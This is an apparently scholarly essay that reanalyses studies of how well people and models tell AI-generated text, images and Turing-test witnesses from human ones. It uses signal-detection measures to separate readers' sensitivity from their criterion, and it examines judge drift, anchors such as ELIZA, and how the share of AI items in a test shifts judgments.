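Kamali and colleagues report that the intelligence analysts who studied the flaws of AI images for half an hour also became more sensitive, with d′ rising by 0.36 (p = 0.003). Their criterion moved by −0.12, towards saying "AI" more readily, but not significantly (p = 0.23). The gain in d′ happens to equal the difference between the two groups of Czech readers, though the analysts judged single images rather than pairs of texts.

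The paper's better-known result, a 9-point rise in accuracy, does not measure the training. The two groups of analysts judged the same two image sets in opposite orders, and the published regression gives these accuracies:

| | Untrained | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 72% | 78% | 6 points |
| Set B | 68% | 73% | 5 points |

The group that went from set B to set A improved by 10 points, from 68% to 78%, and the group that went from A to B improved by 1 point, from 72% to 73%. The 9 points are the difference between these gains. But both groups had the training. The difference reflects how hard the sets were, because the first group moved to easier images and the second to harder ones. Comparing trained with untrained analysts on the same images gives a gain of about 5.5 points.

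It also changes which mistakes seem to have become rarer. Averaged over both sets, analysts recognised about 85.5% of AI images after the training, up from 77.5%, and mistook about 33% of real photographs for AI, down from 36%. Most of the improvement was on AI images, whereas the paper attributes it mainly to real photographs. The figures for d′ and c are sound because Kamali and colleagues averaged them over both orders.

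The analysts' earlier experience with AI, by contrast, seems to have affected how readily they said "AI". Before the training, those who rarely used generative AI mistook 40.5% of real photographs for AI, against 18.5% for daily users. The accuracy of rare and frequent users differed by only four points, so much of the contrast must come from how readily they said "AI", though with about ten people in each group, some of it may be chance.

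### Why the results do not form a trend

It is hard to tell from these studies whether people are getting better over time, because the studies differ so much. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices from 2025 and 2026 and found them too varied to average. Accuracy ranged from 28%, for 20 language instructors judging translations, to 100%, for two expert poets judging poems. In one study of conversations, people recognised the AI 85% of the time when they knew they might meet one, and 52% when they did not.

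Two further sources give enough detail to calculate d′ for text. Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence*, quote both recognition rates from two earlier experiments. Laubrock reports an AUC of 0.82 for people recognising short German chat messages by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. This AUC is the probability that a random AI message seems more machine-like than a random human one, so the forced-choice formula converts it to d′.

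| Source | AI texts | Readers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | GPT-3: stories, news, recipes | untrained crowd workers | 0.0 |
| Quoted by Lebrun and colleagues | GPT-3: lists | participants in an experiment | 0.6 |
| Quoted by Lebrun and colleagues | language-model answers to open questions | participants in an experiment | −0.1 |
| Reviewed by Ramos | academic excerpts in German style | university lecturers | 0.5 |
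| Milička and colleagues | GPT-4o: 100-word Czech passages | mostly students, no feedback | 0.2 |
| Russell and colleagues | GPT-4o: English articles | people who did not write with AI | 0.1 |
| Russell and colleagues | GPT-4o: English articles | selected expert readers | 3.3 |
| Laubrock | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6: chat messages of 25 words | participants in an experiment | 1.3 |

The table does not establish that readers learned to recognise GPT-3 within two years, or that language models have become less human-like since then, although selected rows could suggest either. The two GPT-3 results come from different kinds of text, and a student's chat message may be much harder to imitate than a recipe. For GPT-4o alone, d′ ranges from 0.1 to 3.3 depending on who is reading.

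Ramos suggests that people's accuracy has not meaningfully improved, or at least not fast enough to keep up with the models. The second claim is safer, because accuracy can stay near 50% for years while readers learn a great deal if models improve at the same pace. To detect that learning, an evaluator would have to give today's readers the old texts, which none of the experiments in the table did.

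### What accuracy and hit rates leave out

Many studies publish only the share of correct answers. Lebrun and colleagues' participants, for instance, distinguished AI from human questionnaire answers with 76% accuracy. If half of the answers were human, participants could have recognized 76% of the AI answers and mistaken 24% of the human ones for AI, or recognized 95% and mistaken 43%. Sensitivity would be 1.4 in the first case and 1.8 in the second, and the AI's pass rate would be 24% or 5%. Readers' suspicion could therefore change greatly between two studies that report the same accuracy.

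A hit rate alone is even harder to interpret. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), readers recognised 44.6% of truthful AI-written items and 58.6% of false ones as AI. A hit rate has no fixed chance level, since someone who guesses at random and calls 30% of all items AI will score about 30%, yet the paper describes the first figure as below the 50% chance level. Readers may have found the false items easier to recognise as AI, or they may have suspected AI whenever a story sounded untrue, in which case they would also have suspected false stories written by people.

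*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing ratings of human and AI news. Across 2,318 judgments by 1,054 people, the average ratings differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, and none of the six models stood out. The paper also found that participants fell into groups that responded differently. These differences add to the spread of the ratings, so the pooled figure may understate how well individual readers can tell the two kinds of text apart.

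False alarms can be very common. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, human raters could also call a text a mixture. Of the 18 human texts on which they gave a clear verdict, they called 13 AI, and of 13 fully AI-written texts they called 10 human, giving a d′ of about −1.3. Counting "mixture" as a verdict of AI gives −0.5. Both values are negative because the raters called human texts AI more often than they called AI texts AI. A model tested by these raters would have had a high pass rate, though there were too few texts for the size of d′ to mean much.

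Outside experiments, it is usually unknown whether a person or an AI wrote a text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) studies Amazon reviewers who accuse a book of being machine-written, and leaves open whether they recognise AI or misjudge human authors. Such accusations could rise because there are more AI books, because readers get better at detecting them, or because readers need less evidence before they accuse.

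### Human writing as a moving comparison

The human texts in these tests are changing too. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) ran two commercial detectors on published research abstracts. Neither flagged any from 2013 to 2015. Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, GPTZero flagged 8.9% and Pangram 14.9%. Some of the flagged authors presumably used AI, but others may have written the text themselves after picking up words and habits from AI prose, and a flag doesn't show which of these happened.

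In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), both detectors very rarely gave the label "AI" to admissions essays from before ChatGPT's release. Nobody has a reliable record of which later applicants used AI, so an evaluator can't safely treat their essays as human writing.

Undisclosed AI text makes readers look worse than they are. Suppose that 15% of the "human" texts in a test are really by AI, and take the laboratory readers from the beginning, who call 80% of AI texts and 20% of human texts AI. Their apparent false-alarm rate is then

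0.85 × 20% + 0.15 × 80% = 29%

and their d′ appears to fall from 1.68 to 1.40, although neither they nor the model has changed. Good readers suffer most, because the test counts their correct detections as mistakes. For Russell's experts on GPT-4o articles, the same contamination would raise false alarms from 3% to 17% and lower d′ from 3.3 to 2.4.

If people instead write more like AI, the whole curve for human texts moves towards the curve for AI texts. If it moves a quarter of the way and the laboratory readers keep the same cut-off, they still call 80% of AI texts AI, so the model's pass rate stays at 20%. But false alarms rise from 20% to 34%, and d′ falls to 1.26. In a test with pairs, the model would pass 19% of the time instead of 12%, so it would seem to have become more human-like even though only the human texts had changed.

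When Russell's experts wrongly labeled human text as AI-generated, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the human author had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial". As more people use such words, a clue that once helped readers could lead them to make more mistakes.

Writers can also make their text seem more human. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), only some writers saw a warning about AI detection. Judges who compared one text from each group picked the warned writer's as the human one in 54.1% of 1,999 comparisons. That is a d′ of 0.15, slightly below the 0.19 for Czech readers who tried to tell GPT-4o's text from people's without feedback. A school that announces AI checks could therefore change the human text used for comparison, even if the model and the judges stay the same.

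Recent experiments also have these problems. Russell and colleagues used articles published between October 2022 and December 2024 and acknowledge that some may contain AI edits. Laubrock can't rule out that some students had help from AI with their chat messages. The human passages in the Czech experiment are less likely to contain AI text because they come from a corpus published in 2018. Readers could recognize old texts by their subject matter, but in this experiment GPT-4o continued the same texts, so both passages in a pair had the same starting point.

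## The Turing test across judge pools and model generations

In a Turing test, the judge's questions shape the replies, so different judges see different replies even when the program is unchanged, whereas the passages in a detection study are the same for every reader.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), first circulated as a preprint in 2025, reports the best-known recent version of the test. Each interrogator held two text conversations on a split screen, one with a person and one with an AI system. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which of these two "witnesses" was the person, a forced choice. Participants played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness, and got no feedback. The 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants,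 played 1,023 games.

Some language models received only a short prompt telling them they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when it had the persona and 36% when it did not. For Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, the figures were 56% and 38%.

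### ELIZA as a check on the judges

The usual rule is that a machine passes if interrogators pick out the person no more often than chance. But if interrogators guessed, they would pick every system as the person 50% of the time, so a pass could mean that the machine was convincing or that the judges were careless. Jones and Bergen therefore included ELIZA, a fairly simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Interrogators picked it as the person in 23% of its games, significantly less than half in both groups of participants, so they can't all have been guessing.

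ELIZA is attractive as an anchor because its rules are fixed and no company can withdraw it, but its win rate also depends on what people think AI is like. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Someone who had used only clumsy chatbots might have drawn the opposite conclusion. As more people get used to polite assistants, ELIZA could win more often even if interrogators pay as much attention as before.

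### Undergraduates and online workers

The forced-choice formula converts each system's win rate into d′, using the interrogators' accuracy (100% minus the win rate) as the proportion correct. A negative d′ means interrogators mistook the machine for the person more than half the time.

| AI witness | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, online workers | d′, undergraduates | d′, online workers | Difference |
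|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | −0.71 | −0.98 | 0.27 |
| LLaMA, persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 0.16 | −0.53 | 0.69 |
| LLaMA, no persona | 26.4% | 47.1% | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 27.7% | 42.1% | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 1.28 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 16.7% | 25.4% | 1.37 | 0.94 | 0.43 |

All six systems did better with the online workers than with the students. An evaluator who tested LLaMA with students one year and online workers the next would have seen its win rate rise from 45% to 65%, and might well have concluded that the developers had improved the model.

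The six differences in the last column average 0.53. They vary, but each figure comes from only 53 to 147 games, and a common shift of about half a unit would fit all six within sampling error. ELIZA's difference alone would be weak evidence, since its standard error is about 0.35 even if we treat every game as independent.

Inattention among online workers can't explain the whole pattern. Inattention adds noise, which pulls every d′ towards zero. That would fit ELIZA's fall from 1.28 to 0.85, but the same increase in noise would have moved GPT-4.5 with the persona from −0.71 to about −0.47, closer to an even split, and it moved to −0.98 instead.

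If the human witnesses had changed, one would expect d′ to shift by the same amount for every system. In a forced choice, d′ is the gap between the machine and the human witness paired with it, and the human side is the one element that all six comparisons share. Each group supplied its own human witnesses. If the online workers' messages seemed half a unit more machine-like than the students', every d′ would drop by half a unit, even with identical interrogators.

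Students may have found human witnesses easier to recognise because of their shared background. As Jones and Bergen point out, they could test each other on campus slang and lunch spots, while the online workers, whose average age was 39, had less in common. Students also asked more about logic and mathematics, and online workers asked more about emotions. Students were more accurate with nearly every strategy, which may mean that they were better interrogators, but they would have had the same advantage if their human witnesses were easier to recognise.

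The prompts also differed, giving models the current course schedule when they played against students and details of the study's pay when they played against online workers. ELIZA has no prompt, so this difference cannot explain its shift. To separate the effect of the interrogators from that of the human witnesses, researchers would have to mix the groups, with students questioning online workers and vice versa.

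### When the interrogator meets one witness

In earlier two-party tests by the same research group, the interrogator talked to a single witness and decided whether it was human. This absolute verdict depends on the interrogator's criterion for calling a witness human. In one of these tests, persona-prompted GPT-4 passed as human 54% of the time, while people passed only 67% of the time, as Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) report in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*. Interrogators thus judged 46% of the AI witnesses and 33% of the human witnesses to be AI, which gives a d′ of 0.34. By the forced-choice formula, the same model would have won only about 40% of three-party games.

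For the same reason, ELIZA's pass rate in a two-party test can't be compared directly with its win rate of 23%. Rathi and colleagues had 109 psychology undergraduates at the same university read transcripts from an earlier two-party test. The students recognised ELIZA as AI 85% of the time, so it passed 15% of the time, but they also mistook 42% of the human witnesses for AI. That gives a d′ of 1.24 and a c of −0.41. Readers with the same d′ and no bias towards answering "AI" would have let ELIZA pass 27% of the time.

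The d′ of 1.24 is close to the 1.28 of the undergraduates in the three-party test. This is mildly reassuring about the stability of this judge pool, though the first group read conversations while the second conducted them, and the human witnesses were different people.

Another result from the transcripts is less reassuring about ELIZA. The original interrogators had spotted it about as often as the new readers did, so by this check the two groups were equally good. Yet the most convincing GPT-4 witness passed 78% of the time with the readers, compared with 50.9% for the original interrogators in the same conversations. (The second figure is close to half by design, because Rathi and colleagues sampled equal numbers of passes and failures for this witness.)

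The readers could not ask questions or see how long a reply took. They also came from the university, while the original interrogators had come through social media, so it is uncertain whether the task or the judge pool made the difference. Judgments of ELIZA did not reveal the effect of either. An anchor that is much easier to recognise than the model of interest can confirm that judges are paying attention, but it is a poor guide to how they will judge a model that is harder to recognise. An older language model with a persona would be a better anchor.

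### Fifteen minutes and a new model

Jones and Bergen later repeated the three-party test with 205 new online workers and 396 games, each lasting exactly 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same kind of persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, while GPT-4.5 had won 76% with online workers in the first experiment. On their own, these win rates suggest that GPT-5 is worse at imitating people.

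Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object that the lower rate could come from the model or from the longer games, and that the replication did not determine which. But LLaMA with the persona and ELIZA took part in both experiments, so they can serve as anchors:

| AI witness, online workers | d′, 5 minutes | d′, 15 minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 0.85 | 1.36 | +0.51 |
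| LLaMA, persona | −0.53 | −0.20 | +0.33 |
| GPT-4.5, then GPT-5, persona | −0.98 | −0.33 | +0.65 |

Both anchors became easier to tell from people, by 0.42 on average. If the new conditions affected GPT-5 equally, they account for about two-thirds of its apparent decline, and without them GPT-5 would have won about 70% of five-minute games. The remaining decline of 0.23 has a standard error of roughly 0.3, so the experiment gives no good evidence that GPT-5 is worse than GPT-4.5 at imitating people.

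The anchors can't show which of the new conditions mattered. Conversations contained almost three times as many messages, and both the interrogators and the human witnesses were new. One reason to expect GPT-5 to do slightly worse is that the persona was not selected for it. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts on seven models and chosen this persona because it worked best with GPT-4.5 and LLaMA.

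### Were the judges too weak?

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, see it as a bad sign that a quarter of interrogators mistook ELIZA for a human. They consider the test environment "problematic and unrepresentative", and note that participants took no quiz on the instructions and received no bonus for a correct answer.

Suppose the interrogators who chose ELIZA as the human were guessing, and those who paid attention never chose it. Guessers would pick ELIZA half the time, so its 23% win rate would mean that interrogators guessed in 46% of games. If they also guessed in 46% of GPT-4.5's games, guessing would account for 23 points of its 73% win rate. The other 50 points would come from the 54% of games with attentive interrogators, who would have chosen GPT-4.5 over the person 93% of the time. Careless judging would then have made GPT-4.5 look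 less convincing than it was.

The objection is stronger when a model's win rate is just below half. LLaMA with the persona won 45% of its games with undergraduates, which counts as a pass because the shortfall from 50% was not statistically significant. But the same calculation lowers this figure only to 43%, and a larger experiment might have found either shortfall significant.

Rahimov and colleagues also argue that a win rate above 50% must come from a faulty experiment, because no machine should beat people at being human. This would follow only if interrogators knew what people are like in such conversations. If they expect a person to be casual and a little sloppy, a model that plays a slangy teenager can match that idea better than a careful stranger does. Jones and Bergen suggest that real people might have done as well as the model if they too had been told to play an introverted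 19-year-old. They also predict that results will change quickly as people's expectations do, which would be judge drift.

Rahimov and colleagues tested a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in two versions of the Turing test to show how much the setting matters. In the simple version, participants chatted for two minutes with one partner, who was always the AI. In the enhanced version, they had to pass a quiz first, then talked to a person and the AI side by side for five minutes and could earn a bonus. When the model had a humanlike prompt, accuracy was 44% in the simple version and 71% in the enhanced one.

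The comparison is a useful warning because the same model received opposite verdicts, but it does not show that the second group judged better. An accuracy of 71% in a forced choice corresponds to a d′ of 0.78. With the same sensitivity, people judging single chats would recognise 44% of AIs if they also called 17% of humans AI. That 17% rate is plausible, but nobody can check it because the simple version contained no humans. The samples were also small, at 41 and 31 participants.

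Temtsin and colleagues report the strongest contrary result. They tested students and staff in a laboratory at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with no time limit. Of 37 interrogators, 36 identified GPT-4-Turbo, which gives a d′ of about 2.7. As a benchmark, comparable interrogators played the game Turing described first, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and only 16 of 37 judged correctly.

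Their own data give little support to their suspicion that short time limits explain earlier passes. Duration did not predict accuracy, and the interrogator was right in all four games against the computer that ended within five minutes. LLaMA also still won 56% of its games when they lasted 15 minutes. The prompt seems a more likely cause. It told GPT-4-Turbo to write formally, in up to two sentences, and to make frequent grammatical errors, a strange combination that is far from the slangy persona. GPT-4o without a persona won only 21% of its games in the three-party test. However, the two experiments share no AI witness, so the effects of the prompt, the model and the interrogators can't be separated.

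### What a text contains and what a judge notices

A machine can pass the Turing test because its writing matches human writing or because the judge misses the differences. Zhao and colleagues call the information a text contains about its authorship *encoding*, and the judge's use of it *readout*. Some of their judges had to find the AI answer in each pair of answers about a short story, and others the human one. The AI was GPT-4 in the first series and GPT-5 in the second.

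Zhao and colleagues calculate d′ for pairs as z(H) − z(F), where a hit means saying "first" when the target answer came first. This gives values √2 times as large as the forced-choice formula does, so the table includes the converted values in parentheses. The last row shows the results for the classifier that sorted the pairs by their linguistic features.

| Judge and task | GPT-4 answers | GPT-5 answers |
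|---|---|---|
| People, find the AI answer | 1.36 (0.96) | 0.77 (0.54) |
| People, find the human answer | 1.10 (0.78) | 0.27 (0.19) |
| GPT-4, then GPT-5, find the AI answer | 0.79 (0.56) | 2.09 (1.48) |
| GPT-4, then GPT-5, find the human answer | −1.11 (−0.78) | 2.01 (1.42) |
| Classifier, share correct | 0.983 (3.0) | 0.925 (2.0) |

On GPT-5's answers, people's d′ was 0.50 lower when they were asked to find the human answer than when they were asked to find the AI answer, even though the two tasks are logically the same when there are only two answers to choose from. This difference is almost as large as the 0.59 between model generations in the first row, so an evaluator who reworded the question between two tests could easily mistake the effect for a model change. Turing tests in the style of Jones and Bergen ask judges to find the human.

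GPT-5's results as a judge may understate its ability. Each pair received only four judgments in each order, and a standard correction treats four out of four as 90%, so no pair could score above 2.56.

The classifier's error rate rose from 1.7% to 7.5%, and its d′ fell by about a third, from 3.0 to 2.0. Comparing its six-point drop in accuracy with the drop in human performance understates how much the texts changed, because percentages are compressed near the top of the scale.

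This allows a rough estimate of how much of the human decline the texts explain. If people had extracted the same fraction of the available information from both sets, their converted d′ for finding the AI answer would have fallen from 0.96 to 0.65. It fell to 0.54, so the texts would explain about three-quarters of the drop. For finding the human answer, the same assumption predicts a fall from 0.78 to 0.53. The actual value was 0.19, so the texts would explain less than half of that drop.

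These shares are very uncertain. The confidence interval for the classifier's accuracy on GPT-4's answers reaches 100%, so the corresponding interval for d′ has no upper limit. The classifier also uses only twelve features, so it may miss differences that people or GPT-5 can detect.

### Old clues and the missing comparison

To see which clues judges relied on, Zhao and colleagues fitted two sets of weights to the twelve features, one to best predict the true author and the other to best predict the judges' choices. They call the agreement between the two sets alignment. It is 1 if judges weight every clue in proportion to its real value, and −1 if they read every clue backwards.

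People's alignment fell from 0.78 to 0.62 when they looked for the AI answer, and from 0.70 to 0.35 when they looked for the human one. They still gave considerable weight to length, although it was no longer a reliable clue. GPT-5's alignment as a judge was about 0.92 in both tasks. GPT-4's had been −0.76 when it looked for the human answer, because it judged longer answers to be human, which explains its negative d′ in that task.

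Asking judges which clues they used cannot safely replace such an analysis, particularly if the judge is a model. GPT-5's explanations listed greater detail as a sign of AI, but it was more likely to judge detailed text as human-written.

People found GPT-5's answers harder to recognise, but the answers were still distinguishable from human writing. This doesn't establish whether the judges had changed. A reader who had learned that chatbots are long-winded, and kept using that rule, would do well on GPT-4 and badly on GPT-5 without any judge drift, because only the texts had changed.

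To detect drift, the later judges would have had to see the earlier texts, and the methods show that they did not. The second series contained only GPT-5's answers and newly collected human answers to the same eight stories. Each of the 3,824 participants judged a single pair. The published human results for finding the AI answer therefore fill only two of four possible cells:

| | GPT-4 answers | GPT-5 answers |
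|---|---|---|
| Judges in the first series | 1.36 | not tested |
| Judges in the second series | not tested | 0.77 |

If the second group had also scored 1.36 on the GPT-4 pairs, the change in the texts would account for the whole fall of 0.59. If the group had scored 1.00, a change in the judges would account for 0.36 of the fall. The group might also have scored above 1.36, which would mean that the change in the texts was larger than it appears. The 119 original pairs still exist, and filling the lower left cell for both tasks would take another 1,904 single judgments, as many as the first series needed. The old human answers would have to be included, because the comparison material also changed between the series.

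Judges may change in future. Among people who tried to identify GPT-5's answers, those who often used chatbots had largely dropped the rule about length and looked at punctuation and typos instead. If more people become frequent users, the same GPT-5 answers could become easier to recognise. But Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between chatbot use and accuracy in any of their three experiments. Giving the model a persona with a teenager's writing style may remove the very habits that frequent users have learned to notice.

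## Experiments in which the share of targets changes

In the three-party Turing tests, every interrogator knew that exactly one of the two witnesses was a machine. Someone who reads texts one at a time usually doesn't know how many of them come from an AI and has to form an expectation. That expectation affects the criterion, so a reader may judge the same text differently when only the other texts in the test have changed. Psychologists have studied this by varying the share of *targets*, the items a judge has to find.

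### Where the criterion should be

Suppose a reader wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible. For a text that leaves the impression x, the reader should say "AI" if

P(AI | x) × cost of a miss > P(human | x) × cost of a false alarm

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an AI wrote the text are the prior odds (the share of AI texts divided by the share of human texts) multiplied by the likelihood ratio L(x), which is how many times more often AI texts leave that impression than human texts do. The reader should therefore say "AI" whenever L(x) is greater than

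β = (share of human texts / share of AI texts) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

With two equally wide bell curves, and x measured from the midpoint between them, the logarithm of L(x) is d′ · x. The best criterion is then

c = ln β / d′

If both mistakes cost the same and the share of AI texts rises from 20% to 80%, β falls from 4 to ¼. For a reader with a d′ of 1.5, the best criterion moves by 1.85 units:

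| Share of AI texts | Best c | AI texts called AI | Human texts called AI | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.92 | 43% | 5% | 85% |
| 50% | 0 | 77% | 23% | 77% |
| 80% | −0.92 | 95% | 57% | 85% |

The model's pass rate falls from 57% to 5%, although neither its texts nor the reader's ability has changed. The reader is right to adjust, because keeping c at 0 would give only 77% correct answers in every row. The best c also depends on how bad each kind of error is. A teacher who expects equal numbers of AI and human essays, but considers a false accusation four times as bad as a missed AI essay, should also set c at +0.92.

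The share of AI texts matters most when the evidence is weak. With a d′ of 0.5, the best criterion would move by 5.5 units, and a reader who expected 20% of texts to be AI should label fewer than 1% of the AI texts as AI.

The same formula offers one explanation for the suspicious readers in the laboratory example, whose c fell from 0 to −0.43 with a d′ of about 1.68. A c of −0.43 would be the best criterion for someone who expected 67% of the texts to be AI-written. The readers' suspicion could be a reasonable response to the AI text they had met elsewhere, even if humans still wrote half of the texts in the test.

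Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the problem. Laubrock told models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were by AI. An ideal judge's log-odds that a text was by AI would shift by ln 16, or 2.77, between the lowest and highest shares. Models without post-training, the stage that turns them into assistants, shifted by less than this, and most post-trained models shifted by more.

### Eighteen graphs that biased the next 108

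People also adjust imperfectly, as the students who judged cholesterol graphs for Guthrie and Bishara did. After 18 graphs with feedback, they judged 108 without it, half of which always showed a real effect. Their average results on the later graphs were as follows, with c calculated from the group averages:

| Real effects among the first 18 graphs | Later effects recognised | Later false alarms | c |
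|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 87% | 38% | −0.41 |
| 9 | 78% | 26% | −0.06 |
| 2 | 64% | 19% | +0.26 |

If the graphs had been texts, the same model would have passed 13% of the time after one introduction and 36% after another. The criterion moved by 0.67 units between the two extremes, whereas a suitable shift would have been roughly 3 units for the early graphs and zero for the later ones. The bias did not fade over the 108 graphs.

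In this experiment, the students had to estimate the share of real effects just after the first 18 graphs, which may have drawn their attention to that share. Guthrie and Bishara therefore ran a second experiment with 81 students and asked for the estimate only at the end. The criterion still moved by about 0.4 units.

Kamali and colleagues gave intelligence analysts half an hour of instruction that used a similarly lopsided mix of 50 AI images and seven real photographs. But every analyst saw the same mix, so the experiment can't show whether it affected their criterion.

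### How long the criterion lags

Changing the difficulty of a task can also move the criterion, even if the share of targets stays at half. *The Dynamics of Experimentally Induced Criterion Shifts* (Brown and Steyvers, 2005) measured how quickly this happens. Undergraduates decided whether seven-letter strings were English words. The non-words alternated between easy ones such as "CNOTSUN", with three letters of a real word altered, and hard ones such as "LIBFARY", with one letter altered. When the non-words are harder, it makes sense to require more evidence before answering "word".

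The real words came from the same pool throughout, so if people recognised them more or less often, the people must have changed. When the non-words became harder, false alarms rose sharply at once, but recognition of real words declined only gradually. Brown and Steyvers fitted a model in which sensitivity changes immediately and the criterion changes some trials later. The average lag was 22, 13 and 15 trials in three experiments with words, and about 8 in a fourth, in which people judged whether more arrows pointed left or right.

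In the first experiment, 22% of the participants adjusted within five trials, while 20% took more than 40. In the third experiment, a coloured label showed whether each block would be easy or hard and stayed on the screen, but the lag was no shorter than in the second experiment, which had no warnings.

These results complicate the use of anchors. If an evaluator replaces a model with a more human-like one, readers may start to demand more evidence before they accept any text as human. They would then reject more of the unchanged human texts that serve as anchors, and the evaluator would record judge drift caused by the new model. Session length also matters, because a reader who judges only five texts, as in the GPT-3 experiment by Clark and colleagues, may finish before adjusting at all.

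People adjusted within a couple of dozen trials here but not over 108 graphs. One likely reason is that harder non-words look different, whereas a change in the share of real effects is hard to notice unless people are told the answers.

### Rare targets and wider categories

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports that people may widen a category when examples of it become rare. In the first study, 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, was blue. For one group, 50% of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other, after the first 200 dots, that share fell in steps to 6%. By the end, the second group called dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The first group judged the colours as before, so time and fatigue alone can't explain the change.

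Levari and colleagues then tried to prevent the effect:

- They told participants in advance that blue dots would become less common.
- They asked people to judge each colour consistently, and offered some of them the chance of a $10 bonus for doing so.
- They cut the share abruptly from 50% to 6%.

The category widened every time. When blue dots became more common instead, it narrowed.

Two further studies used more complex categories. As threatening faces became rare, 48 students began to see more of the neutral faces as threatening. Another 84 students played members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4%, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as a plan to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it is a remedy for itching.

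This could help explain the votes on Chatbot Arena. As the models improved, bad answers should have become rarer, yet "both are bad" kept about the same share of all votes, and people rejected the same pairs more often. Both results would follow if voters' category of "bad" had widened. But Levari's participants judged hundreds of items in one sitting, whereas Arena voters would have to widen the category mainly through using chatbots elsewhere. None of these studies tested such slow, scattered exposure.

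### Rare targets that people miss

Research on visual search had found what looks like the opposite. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005) reported that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a later experiment by Jeremy Wolfe's group, people searched simulated X-rays of luggage for guns and knives, and missed a much larger share of them when 2% of the bags contained one than when 50% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that miss rates in such experiments can rise from 10% to 30% or 40% solely because targets become rarer.

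Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), while their sensitivity did not reliably change. These standard deviations measure differences between people, not a judge's own noise, so the figure is not comparable with the 1.85 units of the ideal observer. The figure may also be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data.

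A stricter criterion may not be the only reason people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches in which 10% or 50% of trials contained a target, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If readers paid less attention when AI texts were rare, they could miss even obvious ones, and teaching them to be more suspicious would not solve that.

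### Feedback and the direction of the shift

Rare targets made people stricter in luggage searches and more lenient with coloured dots. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) produced both results with the same dots. They analysed data from 51 people, who each judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without. In both conditions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200. People then called fewer dots blue at every point on the colour range when they got feedback, but called more of them blue when they didn't. Their sensitivity stayed largely the same.

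Lyu and colleagues suggest that people adjust their criterion based on their mistakes if they can see them, and otherwise based on how often they give each answer. A judge with a d′ of 1.5 and a neutral criterion who saw 400 dots, 10% of them blue, would miss about 9 blue dots and wrongly call about 82 others blue. With feedback, the judge would see that nearly all the mistakes were false alarms, which is a reason to become stricter. Without feedback, the judge would notice only that they now rarely answered "blue", might suspect that they had grown too strict, and would compensate by giving that answer more often.

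Whether people search for a target or classify a single item doesn't seem to determine how they respond when targets are rare. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a T among Ls, with a T present in 80% or 20% of the trials. The 106 people who got feedback missed more Ts when they were rare. The 98 who got none showed no reliable change in misses but gave more false alarms.

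But feedback does not always reverse the direction. Caruso and colleagues describe two other tasks, spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, in which rare targets made people stricter only if they got feedback. Without feedback, people did not reliably become more lenient. The blood-cell study, *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), found this pattern in both experts and novices.

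The effect of feedback can also last after the feedback ends. In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, which used rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had already completed the part with feedback did not widen the category afterwards.

### When an AI evaluation changes its mix

An evaluator can change the share of AI texts without meaning to. Suppose a test contains 50 human texts and 50 from one model. Adding 50 texts from each of three new models raises the share of AI texts from 50% to 80%. The old model's pass rate may then change because of the added texts, much as old synthetic voices scored lower when rated alongside better ones.

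Whether the pass rate will rise or fall is hard to predict. Readers who realise that most of the texts are now by AI should become more suspicious. But most evaluations withhold feedback, partly because it trains the readers. Readers who see only their own answers may start to reserve "AI" for the most obvious cases. For a reader with a d′ of 1.5, a criterion shift as large as that of Guthrie and Bishara's students, centred on neutral, would lower the pass rate from 34% to 14% or raise it from 14% to 34%. No standard correction can cover both cases, so the share of AI texts has to stay the same between rounds, in the practice items as well as in the test. Even then, readers may arrive with new expectations formed outside the evaluation.

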